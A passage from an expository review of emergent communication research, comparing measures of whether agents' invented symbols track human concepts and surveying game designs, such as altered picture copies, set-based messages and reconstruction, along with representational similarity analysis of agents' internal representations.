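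An nMI of 0.50 is near what chance can produce, and 0.58 is a modest improvement. With 2,048 symbols and 50,000 photographs, each symbol covers only about 24 photographs. Even if the sender picked symbols at random, those 24 would fall into a small, accidental selection of the 1,000 categories, which raises the nMI. By a rough calculation, random symbols spread evenly over 1,000 equal categories would reach an nMI of about 0.51, and less even use would lower this somewhat. Dessì and colleagues checked for this chance effect with a shuffling test. The score of 0.50 passed, so the link to the categories was real though probably weak. A third pair, which trained on identical copies and shared one vision network, found the target among noise 85 per cent of the time, but its nMI was indistinguishable from chance.

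According to *The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity* (2017), normalised mutual information favours groupings with more groups, regardless of what else they have in common. *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection* (Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman, 2023) traces the bias to two causes. The formula omits the information in the table of counts itself, and dividing by an average of both entropies makes the score depend on the grouping under test. In an emergent language the sender determines that grouping, so changing the number of symbols it uses can change the score even if the symbols are no better connected to the labels.

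Adjusted mutual information (AMI) deals with chance explicitly. Carmeli, Belinkov and Meir (2024), in *Concept-Best-Matching*, give the formula as

AMI = (I − E[I]) / (max(H(M), H(L)) − E[I])

where M stands for messages, L for labels, and E[I] for the mutual information that shuffling would produce on average. A perfect code scores 1, a typical random code 0, and a code that does worse than random scores below 0. For the 16 objects and colour labels, E[I] is about 0.56 bits, so code A scores 1 and code B −0.39. Code D, with its 16 proper names, has an nMI of 0.67 but an AMI of 0.

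The adjustment doesn't change what mutual information measures. *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication* (2024) cites work by Guo and colleagues that found mutual information between messages and inputs was not enough to predict how well a code transfers to other tasks, and linked this to the distance between inputs that share a message. Codes A and B carry equal information about the target but differ in this distance.

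### Matching single symbols to single concepts

A score for whole messages can't show what each symbol in a longer message contributes. Bogin, Geva and Berant (2018), in *Emergence of Communication in an Interactive World with Consistent Speakers*, proposed a measure called context independence, which is high when each concept has one symbol and that symbol stands for no other concept. For each concept c, one finds the symbol v that most strongly indicates it, the one with the highest probability p(c|v). Then

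CI = (1/number of concepts) × Σ p(v|c) × p(c|v)

The factor p(v|c) falls if the sender uses several symbols for one concept, and p(c|v) falls if it uses one symbol for several concepts. The score runs from 0 to 1. Under code A, both factors equal 1 for every colour, so the score is 1. Under code B, a red object gets each symbol a quarter of the time, and each symbol is used for a red object a quarter of the time, so the score is 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16.

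When a message has several symbols and a task has several concepts, the matches between them have to be estimated. Bogin and colleagues estimated the probabilities with IBM Model 1, an early machine-translation method that learns which words correspond across two languages from many sentence pairs. Their speaker told a listener what to do in a small grid world, such as collect two yellow blocks. They also tested an artificial speaker that assigned each task a fixed, randomly chosen string of symbols. Listeners learned these strings and completed practically every task that involved only collecting blocks. But the strings scored only 0.09 to 0.17, because no part of them stood for "yellow" or "two". A speaker that produced random symbols scored 0.01 to 0.03, and the best trained speakers averaged 0.62.

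In one trained language that scored 0.74, the speaker used symbol 7 in every message about yellow blocks. It used symbol 8 only in messages about blue blocks, but switched to symbol 9 for three blue blocks. Such synonyms are common in human languages, but they lower the score. The score also depends on the numbers of symbols and concepts, so Bogin and colleagues advise comparing only set-ups in which both are the same.

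Concept-Best-Matching, which Carmeli and colleagues introduced, goes a step further and produces a small dictionary. It works like this:

1. Write the symbols in one column and the concepts in another, and connect each symbol to each concept with a line.
2. Give each line a weight, the number of times the symbol occurred in a message about that concept.
3. Choose lines so that no symbol and no concept has more than one, and so that the total weight is as large as possible. A standard method, the Hungarian algorithm, finds the best choice efficiently.
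4. Divide the total by Q, a sum over all messages in which each adds its number of symbols or its number of concepts, whichever is larger.

The score lies between 0 and 1. For colours, code A scores 16/16 = 1. Under code B every line has a weight of 1 and the best choice has four lines, so the score is 4/16. Whatever remains unmatched shows where the code fails: one symbol for several concepts, several symbols for one concept, or concepts without any symbol.

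Carmeli and colleagues tried this on games in which the sender describes a whole set of targets that share a feature, such as all the yellow shapes. In one game with 17 concepts (shapes, colours and positions), the agents picked out the targets with 84 per cent accuracy and used 11 symbols. The algorithm matched 10 of these to a concept, for a score of 0.62. With 50 concepts and descriptions of four concepts each, scores fell to 0.23 and 0.24. In a run with a deliberately oversized vocabulary, accuracy reached 99 per cent, but the sender used 3,899 different symbols for 17 concepts, and only 46 of the 4,000 symbols it sent fitted the best match. Because every message in that test was unique, grouping the inputs by message would give a purity of 100 per cent.

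Two years later, Carmeli, Meir and Belinkov (2026), in *CtD*, trained agents in two stages. In the first, all targets in a round shared exactly one concept, as a blue circle and a blue square do. In the second, the sender had to combine what it had learned into longer descriptions. On artificial objects with five attributes, the agents then scored a perfect 1.00 on accuracy, AMI, context independence and concept matching. Agents that skipped the first stage scored 0.25 on both accuracy and matching. However, the labels used to group objects in the first stage were also used in the scoring, and the vocabulary had exactly as many symbols as there were concepts. The result shows that agents can learn concepts the designers have laid out for them, but not that they can invent those concepts unaided.

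In the same experiments, the scores disagreed sharply when Carmeli and colleagues turned objects of this kind into QR codes, so that the attributes no longer corresponded to separate visible features. Agents without the first training stage reached 98 per cent accuracy and an AMI of 0.94, but a context independence of only 0.01 and a matching score of 0.17. Whole messages identified whole objects, but no single symbol stood for an attribute. The code would therefore look closely tied to the labels if judged by AMI alone, and meaningless if judged by context independence alone.

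### Distances instead of labels

Topographic similarity is high when similar objects get similar messages, and it does not require sorting objects into categories. To compute it, one measures how different the objects are and how different their messages are for every pair of objects, then calculates the Spearman rank correlation between the two lists. This correlation shows whether larger differences between objects go with larger differences between messages, and it ranges from −1 to 1. The usual distance between messages is the edit distance, the smallest number of symbol changes, insertions and deletions needed to turn one message into the other. For objects with listed attributes, one can count the attributes that differ. For photographs, researchers usually compare the lists of numbers that a vision network produces.

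If the distance between the 16 objects counts both colour and shape, code A scores 0.61 rather than 1 because it leaves out shape. Code B scores −0.41 because objects that share a symbol always differ in both colour and shape.

With longer messages, a sender can identify every object and still score badly. A sender that uses one symbol for the colour and a second for the shape scores a perfect 1. A sender that takes its two symbols from two suitably chosen Latin squares identifies every object just as exactly, but it scores −0.67, because objects that share a colour or a shape get messages that differ in both symbols. Omoto and Taniguchi (2026) point out in *EmCom-Diffusion* that a code could record everything in a photograph and still score near zero if similar photographs received unrelated messages.

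*Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* (2020) called topographic similarity the standard way to measure whether a message is built from meaningful parts. It found no correlation between its measures of this property and the agents' ability to describe new combinations of attributes. Agents could describe new combinations even with codes in which the attributes were highly entangled. In the 2024 tests by Carmeli and colleagues, with 50 concepts and one concept per description, the agents with higher topographic similarity (0.45 against 0.07) had lower accuracy (86 against 92 per cent) and a lower concept-matching score (0.38 against 0.73).

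The measure nonetheless remains common. *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (2026) takes a high value to mean that a language is based on the attributes of the images. This is reasonable if the distances between images reflect those attributes, although the score doesn't show which attributes matter. A low value is harder to interpret, because even a flawless code need not score 1 if no single letter stands for an attribute. *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* includes a code of this kind, so it reports each score as a fraction of what the flawless version would get on the same objects.

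Omoto and Taniguchi counted two photographs as similar if a vision network ranked them among the closest 1 per cent of all pairs. Of the pairs whose messages differed by a single edit, 18.5 per cent were similar by this standard, far more than the 1 per cent expected if message distance were unrelated to visual similarity. At three edits the share dropped to 3.7 per cent. Message distance in their language therefore loosely followed visual similarity, although they present the 81.5 per cent of single-edit pairs that were not similar as a failure of the measure.

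They also compared a photograph with two others, one similar and one not, whose messages were equally far from its own. Topographic similarity can't distinguish the two because it relies on message distance. Concept-Best-Matching, with 80 object categories as its concepts, picked the similar photograph 69 per cent of the time when the messages differed by one edit and 55 per cent when they differed by three, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The messages evidently encoded some information about these images that the 80 categories don't cover, or that depends on combinations of symbols a one-to-one dictionary can't express.

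### What the labels leave out

All these scores depend on the labels or distance measure that a person chooses. For example, if a researcher labels the 16 objects by shape alone and then scores code A, the colour code, topographic similarity counts only shape.

| | Code A, colour labels | Code A, shape labels | Code B, colour labels | Code D, colour labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purity | 100% | 25% | 25% | 100% |
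| Purity above chance | 51 points | −24 points | −24 points | 0 |
| Normalised mutual information | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Adjusted mutual information | 1 | −0.39 | −0.39 | 0 |
| Context independence | 1 | 1/16 | 1/16 | 1/4 |
| Concept-Best-Matching | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Topographic similarity | 1 | −0.25 | −0.25 | undefined |

When objects are labelled by shape, a vocabulary that names their colours scores exactly the same as an arbitrary code. Topographic similarity is undefined for code D because all its messages are equally far apart. Peters and colleagues list this dependence on predefined labels as a major limitation of grounding measures in general. A low score can therefore mean either that the symbols follow no concept or that they follow one the researcher didn't list.

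The second explanation is that the photographs' labels may not match the groups that symbols pick out. Dessì and colleagues looked at random samples of the images behind their sender's nine most frequent symbols. One symbol went with birds on branches, another with dogs indoors, and another with things that glow in the dark. People recognise these groups at once, but the labels name objects such as particular breeds of dog, so a symbol for "dogs indoors" scores lower for mixing breeds and leaving out dogs outdoors.

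A high score that survives correction for chance is good evidence that knowing the symbol helps someone guess the label, but it isn't evidence that the symbol tracks the label itself. *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* (2025) treats each message as a group of photographs that share one concept. It reports an F1 score, which penalises both wrong and missed assignments, of 0.643 over 12 categories, and suggests that the messages capture the concepts in the images. They may, but photographs of one category also look alike, so a code for visual resemblance would produce much the same groups. Dessì and colleagues used an ordinary clustering method to group photographs by visual similarity, measured by the features of a vision network that had never played the game. These clusters reached an nMI of 0.59 with the object categories, slightly above the best sender's 0.58.

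More photographs of the same kind don't help, because the properties still occur together. One symbol in that study seemed to stand for mammals in the grass. If nearly all the cows in a collection stand in a meadow, a sender that responds to green backgrounds scores about the same as one that responds to cows. Pictures of cows on a beach would distinguish the two.

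## Experiments that redesign the game

Researchers can also train agents on pictures of cows on beaches, so that the agents lose if they refer to cows with a symbol for green backgrounds. Since 2017, researchers have changed the channel, the pictures and the goal of the referential game, and measured whether the symbols moved closer to human concepts.

### Smaller vocabularies

Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, responded to reports that agents readily invented languages people could interpret. Their game had 64 objects, one for each combination of four colours, four shapes and four styles, such as dotted or dashed. One agent, the answerer, saw an object. The other, the questioner, could not see it but had to find out two of its attributes, such as colour and shape. The questioner sent one symbol and the answerer replied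 with one. They did this twice, and then the questioner named the two attributes. The agents trained on 80 per cent of the objects, and the researchers used the rest to test whether the agents' code covered new combinations.

Kottur and colleagues ran the game with three different channels:

- When each agent had 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and used pairs of symbols as serial numbers for whole objects. Both "14, 31" and "40, 1" stood for a red filled triangle.
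- When the questioner had 3 symbols and the answerer 12, there was exactly one symbol for each attribute and one for each attribute value. The agents did not use them that way. The questioner's first symbol announced which two attributes it wanted, and the answerer's two replies jointly picked out one of the 16 possible answers. The second reply meant nothing without the first.
- When the questioner had 3 symbols and the answerer only 4, and the experimenters also erased the answerer's memory between rounds, each question came to stand for one attribute. After the colour question, reply 1 always meant blue. After the shape question, it always meant triangle.

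All three pairs won every training game. On new objects, they named both attributes correctly 25.6, 38.5 and 74.4 per cent of the time. The test was small. Thirteen held-out objects with six tasks each would make 78 questions, and the scores match 20, 30 and 58 correct answers. The differences are still large, and the pairs whose codes one would expect to extend to new objects scored higher.

The four-symbol game left the agents almost no other way to win, however. Two replies with four options each allow 16 outcomes, and each task has 16 possible answers, so every answer needs its own pair of replies. The reply to the colour question is used in both the colour-and-shape task and the colour-and-style task, and it can be fully informative in both only if it depends on colour alone. Kottur and colleagues had in effect ruled out the other codes one by one. They also cut the vocabulary and removed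 the memory in the same step, so the experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed.

A small vocabulary does not reliably have this effect. Rodríguez Luna, Hupkes and colleagues (2020), in *Internal and external pressures on language emergence*, gave the sender tiny pictures, each showing a single figure that varied in shape, colour, size and position on a three-by-three grid. The receiver chose among four pictures. In some runs, the training rule also included a penalty on the sender that favoured short messages and few distinct symbols. This cut the average message from 11 symbols to 6.1 and the number of symbols in use from about 21 to 13, while success fell only from 99 to 98 per cent.

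To find out what the messages contained, Rodríguez Luna and colleagues trained a separate network to read each message and predict the properties of the picture. Without the penalty, the network recovered the colour 84 per cent of the time and the size 86 per cent. With the penalty, these rates fell to 45 and 60 per cent, against 33 and 50 for guessing. The network still recovered the figure's row and column more than 90 per cent of the time. The agents had shortened their messages mainly by dropping colour and size.

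A large vocabulary also does not necessarily prevent symbols from following categories. In a 2021 study, Dessì and colleagues had agents play a game with photographs from 1,000 categories and varied the vocabulary from 512 to 4,096 symbols. The normalised mutual information between symbols and category labels rose from 0.48 at 512 symbols to 0.58 at 2,048 and then stayed level, and the sender never used more than about 2,600 symbols. This score tends to rise with the number of groups anyway, so the increase may mean little, but the extra symbols did not visibly weaken the match with the categories.

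### Uneven features

In most artificial games every colour and shape is equally common, unlike in the real world. Dessí, Crepaldi and colleagues (2019), in *Focus on What's Informative and Ignore What's not*, tested whether this matters. Their objects were lists of five features with four possible values each. In one condition all values were equally likely. In the other, the first feature took one value 75 per cent of the time. The sender sent one symbol per game from a set of 1,100, more than enough to give each of the 1,024 possible objects its own symbol. The receiver chose between the target and one distractor. The results are averages over about 1,000 training runs for each condition.

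The pairs won 98.6 per cent of games in the even world and 98.5 per cent in the uneven one, using only about 50 symbols in each. The mutual information between the symbol and each feature could reach 2 bits for an even feature and 1.15 bits for the uneven one. In the even world it averaged 0.60 to 0.62 bits for every feature, but in each run three of the five features scored higher than the other two, and which three varied from run to run. In the uneven world it fell to 0.07 bits for the uneven feature and rose to between 0.76 and 0.84 for the other four.

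Ignoring the lopsided feature made sense because two random objects share its value about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for an even feature, so naming it rules out the distractor less often. The rise in the other four made the symbols somewhat more like feature words. In the even world, the symbols had an entropy of 5.46 bits, of which the five features together account for only about 3. If the sender always gives the same object the same symbol, the remaining 2.4 bits must concern combinations of features, like the information in code B. In the uneven world this remainder fell to about 2 bits, which was still more than a third of what the symbols conveyed.

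Rodríguez Luna and colleagues made a similar change to their pictures, so that some shapes were more common than others and each shape had typical colours. Without the penalty on length, the separate network could then recover the shape from the messages 80 per cent of the time, up from 56 per cent in the standard game. Its accuracy for colour rose from 84 to 91 per cent. Part of this gain may be an artefact, because if triangles are usually red, a message that conveys only "red" also allows a good guess at the shape. Always guessing the most common shape is also right more than 33 per cent of the time.

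The choice of distractors can also determine which properties are useful to name. For this reason, *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* defines four levels of difficulty, from distractors unrelated to the target to distractors that closely resemble it.

### Different views of the target

If both agents receive the same picture, they can agree on any detail of it, down to the brightness of individual pixels. Lazaridou and colleagues removed this option in their second game by giving the agents different pictures of the same concept, but this requires someone to sort the pictures by concept first. Several later experiments altered a single picture instead.

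In one game designed by Rodríguez Luna and colleagues, the receiver's copy of the target had the same shape, colour and size as the sender's but could be in a different position. In another, the two copies differed in brightness. The table gives the share of messages from which the separate network recovered each property, averaged over three runs without the length penalty.

| Game | Shape | Colour | Size | Row | Column |
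|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copies | 56% | 84% | 86% | 98% | 98% |
| Different position | 84% | 100% | 100% | 33% | 33% |
| Different brightness | 54% | 82% | 81% | 100% | 100% |
| Guessing | 33% | 33% | 50% | 33% | 33% |

When position no longer helped, the agents stopped communicating it and described the figure instead. Changing the brightness had almost no effect, probably because the agents could still rely on position.

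Success fell to 91 per cent in the game with different positions, but even a perfect code would win only about 92 per cent of these games. There are 18 combinations of shape, colour and size, so one of the three random distractors sometimes matches the target in all three properties.

Rodríguez Luna and colleagues also retrained the agents without red triangles, blue squares and green circles, then tested them on those figures. The pair from the different-position game found the target 33 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for guessing, and the pair from the standard game found it 60 per cent of the time. The comparison is unfair, because a code for position works for a red triangle whether or not the agents saw one in training. The result does show that messages from which a reader can recover colour and shape may still fail on a new combination of the two.

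Mihai and Hare asked how far agents given photographs drift towards hashing. A hash is a short code calculated from data that identifies an item without describing it. Their first study, *Avoiding hashing and encouraging visual semantics in referential emergent language games* (Mihai and Hare, 2019), relied on single trained models. *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (Mihai and Hare, 2021) repeated and extended it with averages over seven runs. Mihai and Hare used Havrylov and Titov's game, with 128 candidates, on small photographs from ten classes, such as cars.

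Mihai and Hare's measure is based on the receiver's mistakes and near misses. The receiver ranks all 128 pictures by how well they fit the message. Other cars should rank high if the message conveys "car", but should be scattered at random if it is a hash. Mihai and Hare counted how many of the top five pictures belonged to the target's class, and calculated the average rank of all pictures in that class. A perfect class code that also identified the target would score 5 on the count and about 7 on the average rank. They put the values for perfect hashing at close to 1 and 60, but the count should be about 1.4, because the target ranks first and the other four pictures, chosen at random, would include 0.4 of its class on average.

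| Pictures | Vision network | Success | Same class in top five | Average rank of class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copies | Trained on labelled photographs | 90% | 1.86 | 46 |
| Identical copies | Learned in the game | 94% | 1.50 | 57 |
| Sender's copy rotated | Learned in the game | 92% | 1.59 | 56 |
| Both copies altered separately | Trained on labelled photographs | 48% | 2.14 | 38 |
| Both copies altered separately | Learned in the game | 72% | 2.00 | 42 |
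| Sender's copy rotated and noisy, sender also predicts the rotation | Learned in the game | 72% | 2.05 | 43 |

With identical copies and no outside training, the agents were very close to hashing. Using a vision network trained on human labels moved them away from it, so some of the meaning in earlier experiments with such networks came from those labels. Cropping, flipping and recolouring the two copies separately had a slightly larger effect without any labels. So did a second task that required the sender to work out how far its picture had been turned, which is easier for a network that recognises the object. (In the 2019 study, Mihai and Hare noted that the two tasks pulled the vision network in opposite directions.) But even the best of these scores is much nearer to hashing than to a class code, and success fell by about 20 points, partly because the game was harder. A message that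 conveyed only the class would win 7 per cent of games, so all these codes must also have carried information specific to the picture.

Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, had already found that agents could align their internal representations almost perfectly without capturing what the pictures showed. Dessì and colleagues borrowed the noise test described earlier from that work. Agents trained on identical copies failed the test by communicating about noise, while agents trained on separately altered copies passed.

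Other results from the same experiment support this. On ordinary new photographs, agents trained on identical copies found the target 91 per cent of the time, against 82 per cent for agents trained on altered copies. When Dessì and colleagues altered the test photographs as well, the agents trained on identical copies fell to 1.9 per cent, while those trained on altered copies still reached 66 per cent. They also trained a simple classifier to name the object from the sender's internal picture features. It was right 59 per cent of the time with features from the altered-copy game and less than 5 per cent with features from the identical-copy game. Both games used the same photographs, categories and network, so the alterations caused the difference.

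Agents can pass the noise test without altered copies, though. In an appendix, Dessì and colleagues trained the "informed" sender of Lazaridou and colleagues with 127 distractors and identical copies. It scored 31 per cent on photographs and stayed at chance on noise. Its vision network had already been trained on labelled photographs, but so had that of the original informed sender, which failed the test when Bouchacourt and Baroni ran it. Dessì and colleagues did not resolve the discrepancy.

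More recent work varies the agents as well as the pictures. *Emergent Communication between Heterogeneous Visual Agents through Decentralized Learning* (2026) pairs agents that have different visual systems to study which visual information their shared symbols can preserve. In the population experiments of *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, Toquebiau and colleagues measure how often two agents would use the same symbol for the same scene, and find that languages with more agreement are easier to learn. Agreement doesn't show that agents have concepts, since a population in which everyone used code B would agree perfectly. The design also allows relational codes, because the speaker favours symbols that fit the target better than they fit the other items, and in a scene with two items a shared ranking like the one in code C meets that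 requirement.

### Messages about sets

A message about one red triangle can mention anything about it, but a message about ten is more useful if it mentions what they have in common. Mu and Goodman (2021), in *Emergent Communication of Generalizations*, compared three games built on this idea. In the reference game, all the targets were copies of one picture. In the set game, the targets were different pictures that fitted one concept, and both agents received the same pictures. In the concept game, the two agents received different pictures of the same concept. The receiver judged each picture separately, so guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy.

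The experiments used artificial shapes and photographs of birds. For the shapes, the set and concept games had 312 concepts, such as "blue", "blue or rectangle" and "not red", and the sender could use up to five symbols per message from a vocabulary of 14. For the birds, each concept was a species. Mu and Goodman measured how unpredictable the message was given the concept, in bits, and the adjusted mutual information (AMI) between messages and concepts. The figures below are averages over five runs.

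| Pictures | Game | Success on new concepts | Unpredictability of message | AMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | Reference | 98% | 7.3 bits | 0.04 |
| Shapes | Set | 87% | 3.9 bits | 0.59 |
| Shapes | Concept | 75% | 2.4 bits | 0.66 |
| Birds | Reference | 89% | 5.9 bits | 0.05 |
| Birds | Set | 78% | 5.2 bits | 0.17 |
| Birds | Concept | 73% | 4.1 bits | 0.26 |

An unpredictability of 7.3 bits is equivalent to the sender choosing among about 160 equally likely messages for the same concept. In the concept game, the equivalent is about five messages. One sender usually described red triangles with the same five-symbol string, and less often with the first two symbols swapped.

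The reference game covered only the 30 combinations of a colour and a shape, so the rows for shapes aren't directly comparable. Mu and Goodman also tested all three kinds of trained agents on the reference game, where they all faced the same concepts. The AMI was 0.04 for agents trained on that game, 0.43 for those trained on sets and 0.60 for those trained on concepts. Agents trained on the reference game scored 56 per cent on the set game and 50 per cent, which is chance, on the concept game, even when the concepts were colour-and-shape combinations. Their near-perfect scores on the reference game had depended on features of particular pictures.

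Topographic similarity also rose as Mu and Goodman increased the number of targets, in both games and with both kinds of picture. Giving the agents separate pictures of a single target raised it with birds but not with shapes. The set game is useful because it can raise topographic similarity even when the agents see the same pictures.

The resulting messages were not much like phrases. Mu and Goodman trained a network to build the message for, say, "green and triangle" from the sender's messages for "green" and "triangle", and gave its output to the receiver. On combinations the network had not met, the receiver was right 65 per cent of the time after the set game and 70 per cent after the concept game, compared with 86 and 84 per cent when it got the sender's own messages. The code did have some regular structure, since the network's messages worked better than reusing the message for the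 most similar concept, which gave only 56 per cent. But in the example they print, the message for a green triangle used symbols from "green" and none from "triangle".

Other experiments vary how they ask for messages about a class. In *Emergence of hierarchical reference systems in multi-agent communication* (2022), the receiver has to find any object that fits a concept, which may be as broad as "red" or as narrow as "red filled circle". The most controlled recent case is the two-stage training that Carmeli and colleagues published in 2026. They argue that the first stage, which has several targets for each message, is crucial, and that traditional games with single targets may not be able to produce messages built from concepts. They also fix the length of each message to the number of concepts it must express, so the agents cannot choose the wrong length.

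### Rebuilding the target

*Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication*, by Ben Zion and colleagues, explains mathematically why ordinary referential games need so much modification. They call a code semantically consistent if two items that share a message are, on average, more alike than two items picked at random. They asked whether the best possible codes must have this property, first in a reconstruction game and then in a referential game, which they call discrimination.

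In the reconstruction game, the receiver's score depends on the squared distance between its copy and the target. For a fixed sender's code, the best copy for a given message is the average of all the items that get that message, because the average minimises the total squared distance to them. The remaining error is the spread of the items around their group's average. The total spread of all items is fixed and equals the spread within groups plus the spread between the groups' averages, so the best code, which has the smallest spread within groups, also has the largest spread between them. If any available code puts similar items together, the best one must do so as well.

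In the referential game, by contrast, the best receiver discards every candidate for which the sender would have sent a different message, then guesses among the rest. Its chance of success depends on how many distractors share the target's message. That number depends only on how often the sender uses each message, not on which items the message covers. With one distractor, drawn independently of the target, the best code minimises the sum over messages of P(m)², where P(m) is the frequency of message m. Any code that uses all its messages equally often is optimal, even one that assigns items to messages at random.

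The 16 coloured shapes from the earlier examples show the difference. Each object is described by eight numbers, four for the colours and four for the shapes, with a 1 for its own colour and shape and 0 elsewhere. Codes A and B both use four symbols equally often, so the sum is 1/4 for both, and they are equally good in the referential game. In the reconstruction game, a receiver that learns the colour from code A can copy it exactly but has to average over the shapes, which gives an error of 0.75. Every group in code B contains all four colours and all four shapes, so the receiver has to average over all of them, which gives an error of 1.5, the same as with no message.

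Ben Zion and colleagues then trained agents on small images of shapes and on handwritten digits. They measured the spread of the images that shared a message and compared it with the spread after shuffling images among messages. In the reconstruction game, the spread was 48 per cent below the shuffled level for shapes and 64 per cent below for digits. In the referential game, with 40 distractors, it was 18 and 31 per cent below. Each message in the reconstruction game was also used almost entirely for one digit, although the agents were trained without labels. The agents in the referential game did better than shuffling, so they had not ended up with arbitrary codes. The proof shows only that such codes would win, and the agents presumably avoided them because networks tend to treat similar images similarly.

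Although they grouped better, the shape agents from the reconstruction game were worse at picking the target from 41 candidates. Ben Zion and colleagues found that these agents succeeded 32 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for agents trained on that task.

The proof has two conditions that limit how much one can expect from reconstruction. It assumes that distance between the lists of numbers reflects similarity of meaning, which is doubtful for raw pixels, where a photograph of a white dog on snow may be closer to one of an empty field than to one of a black dog. It also constrains the code only if there are fewer messages than items. Otherwise every item can have its own message, and any code that does this allows a perfect copy. *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations* (2025) deliberately uses a reconstruction game with far more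 possible messages than meanings. It therefore relies on iterated learning for structure, with each generation of agents learning the code from the one before.

### Which changes worked

The most effective changes made agents lose if they used a code for individual items. Having agents send messages about sets had the largest measured effect. It raised the AMI for shapes from 0.04 to about 0.6, and the effect persisted when all agents played the same test game. Using altered copies of pictures has the broadest support, because three research groups working with different pictures all found that it moved codes towards the pictures' content. The alteration has to disrupt the shortcut the agents are using, which a change in brightness did not do. Reconstruction is supported by a proof and by experiments that agree with it, within the limits of its distance measure.

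The evidence for tight channels is weaker. Tight channels produced attribute words in Kottur and colleagues' game, where hardly any other code could win, but in Rodríguez Luna and colleagues' work they removed colour and size from the messages. Uneven frequencies mainly influenced which features the agents talked about. No experiment has compared all these changes on the same pictures with the same score, so any ranking of them is rough. A common starting point would help. *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language* (2025) deliberately uses a simple referential game, partly so that its results can serve as a lower bound for more elaborate designs.

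In all these studies, people decided what counted as a concept. Mu and Goodman sorted the targets into concepts before the game began and scored the messages against the same concepts, as did Carmeli and colleagues. Mihai and Hare counted pictures of the same class. Altered copies need no labels during training, but whoever chooses the alterations decides what the agents should ignore. For example, if the two copies differ at random in colour, a word for "red" is of little use to the agents, even though it is natural to people.

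In the standard game of Rodríguez Luna and colleagues, the clearest case, messages gave the figure's row and column 98 per cent of the time. The researchers preferred the game in which that information disappeared, because they regarded shape and colour as the higher-level properties. But "top left" is an ordinary human concept, and when the Talking Heads agents invented "wogglesplat" for the left side of the board, Steels counted it as a word.

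## Comparing agents' internal representations with their inputs

Most of the measures so far depend on somebody choosing labels, such as "dog" or "top left". Researchers can avoid labels by comparing the agents' internal representations with their inputs. Before an agent sends or reads a symbol, it converts each photograph's list of numbers into a new list, its internal representation. If two photographs of dogs have similar input lists but very different representations in the sender, the sender has lost a similarity that a word for "dog" would depend on. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures how well an agent's representations preserve such similarities across a collection of photographs.

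### RSA with three photographs

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes using it to compare brain activity with computational models, and one individual or species with another. These systems have no units in common, so RSA measures how items relate to one another within each system and compares those relations across systems. For example, given two photographs of dogs and one of a car, it can test whether both systems represent the dogs as more similar to each other than to the car.

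1. Record each photograph's list of numbers in each space. The spaces here are the input (the vision network's output), the sender's internal version and the receiver's.
2. Within each space, calculate how similar the lists are for every pair of photographs. The usual measure is cosine similarity. If each list is an arrow, it is 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.
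3. Rank the pairs in each space from most to least similar.
4. Compare two rankings with Spearman's formula, ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of pairs and d is the difference between a pair's two ranks.

| Pair | Input | Sender | Receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog 1 and dog 2 | 0.87 (1st) | 0.50 (2nd) | 0.64 (2nd) |
| Dog 2 and car | 0.34 (2nd) | 0.94 (1st) | 0.82 (1st) |
| Dog 1 and car | −0.17 (3rd) | 0.17 (3rd) | 0.09 (3rd) |

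Between the input and the sender, the ranks of two pairs differ by one place each, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 2)/(3 × 8) = 0.5. The sender and the receiver rank the pairs identically, so ρ = 1. Both agents differ from the input by placing dog 2 closer to the car than to the other dog. The lists in different spaces can have different lengths, because step 2 compares each list only with others from its own space. The arithmetic is the same as for topographic similarity.

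An RSA score doesn't show which of two spaces is right. Using it to measure grounding requires assuming that the input space is the correct standard, so that moving away from it makes the agents' representations less faithful to what the photographs show. Bouchacourt and Baroni had a reason to assume this, because their inputs came from an upper layer of a network trained to recognise objects, and such layers capture a good deal about what kind of thing a picture shows. The target and distractor were always different concepts, so the agents could have won by preserving the similarities in their inputs. Bouchacourt and Baroni therefore predicted that the agents' representations would move closer to each other and to the input.

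### One hundred runs of each game

They rebuilt both games of Lazaridou and colleagues with the informed sender and 100 symbols, and trained 100 pairs of agents on each game from different random starting points. They counted a run as successful if the pair won at least 80 per cent of its validation games. They calculated RSA on 4,610 new photographs, which make about 10.6 million pairs.

| Game | Outcome | Runs | Sender and receiver | Sender and input | Receiver and input |
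|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same photographs | Successful | 96 | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Same photographs | Failed | 4 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Different photographs | Successful | 19 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Different photographs | Failed | 81 | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.34 |

Only half of the prediction held. In the same-photograph game, successful agents came to arrange the photographs almost identically to each other, but their arrangement matched the input only weakly. Bouchacourt and Baroni concluded that the agents seemed to have to drift from the input in order to communicate. This goes a little beyond the evidence, because only four same-photograph runs failed, and in the other game the successful pairs were slightly closer to the input than the failed ones. The scores do show that agents can win without preserving the similarities among the inputs.

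The second game was also much harder than in the original experiment, where informed pairs won every game. Here 81 of 100 runs failed, and the best pair won only 83 per cent of its games on new photographs.

For some pairs of photographs, the similarity between the agents' representations was very different from the similarity between the inputs. Two photographs of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the input, but −0.27 for the sender and −0.59 for the receiver. Photographs of a cabin in a field and a telephone had a similarity of 0.02 in the input, but 0.94 for the sender and 0.95 for the receiver.

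Such drift could have been a harmless effect similar to categorical perception, in which people who learn a category can become less sensitive to differences within it. The agents never had to distinguish one dog from another, so their representations might have lost those differences. In that case, the agents' representations of photographs of the same concept should have been more alike than the corresponding inputs.

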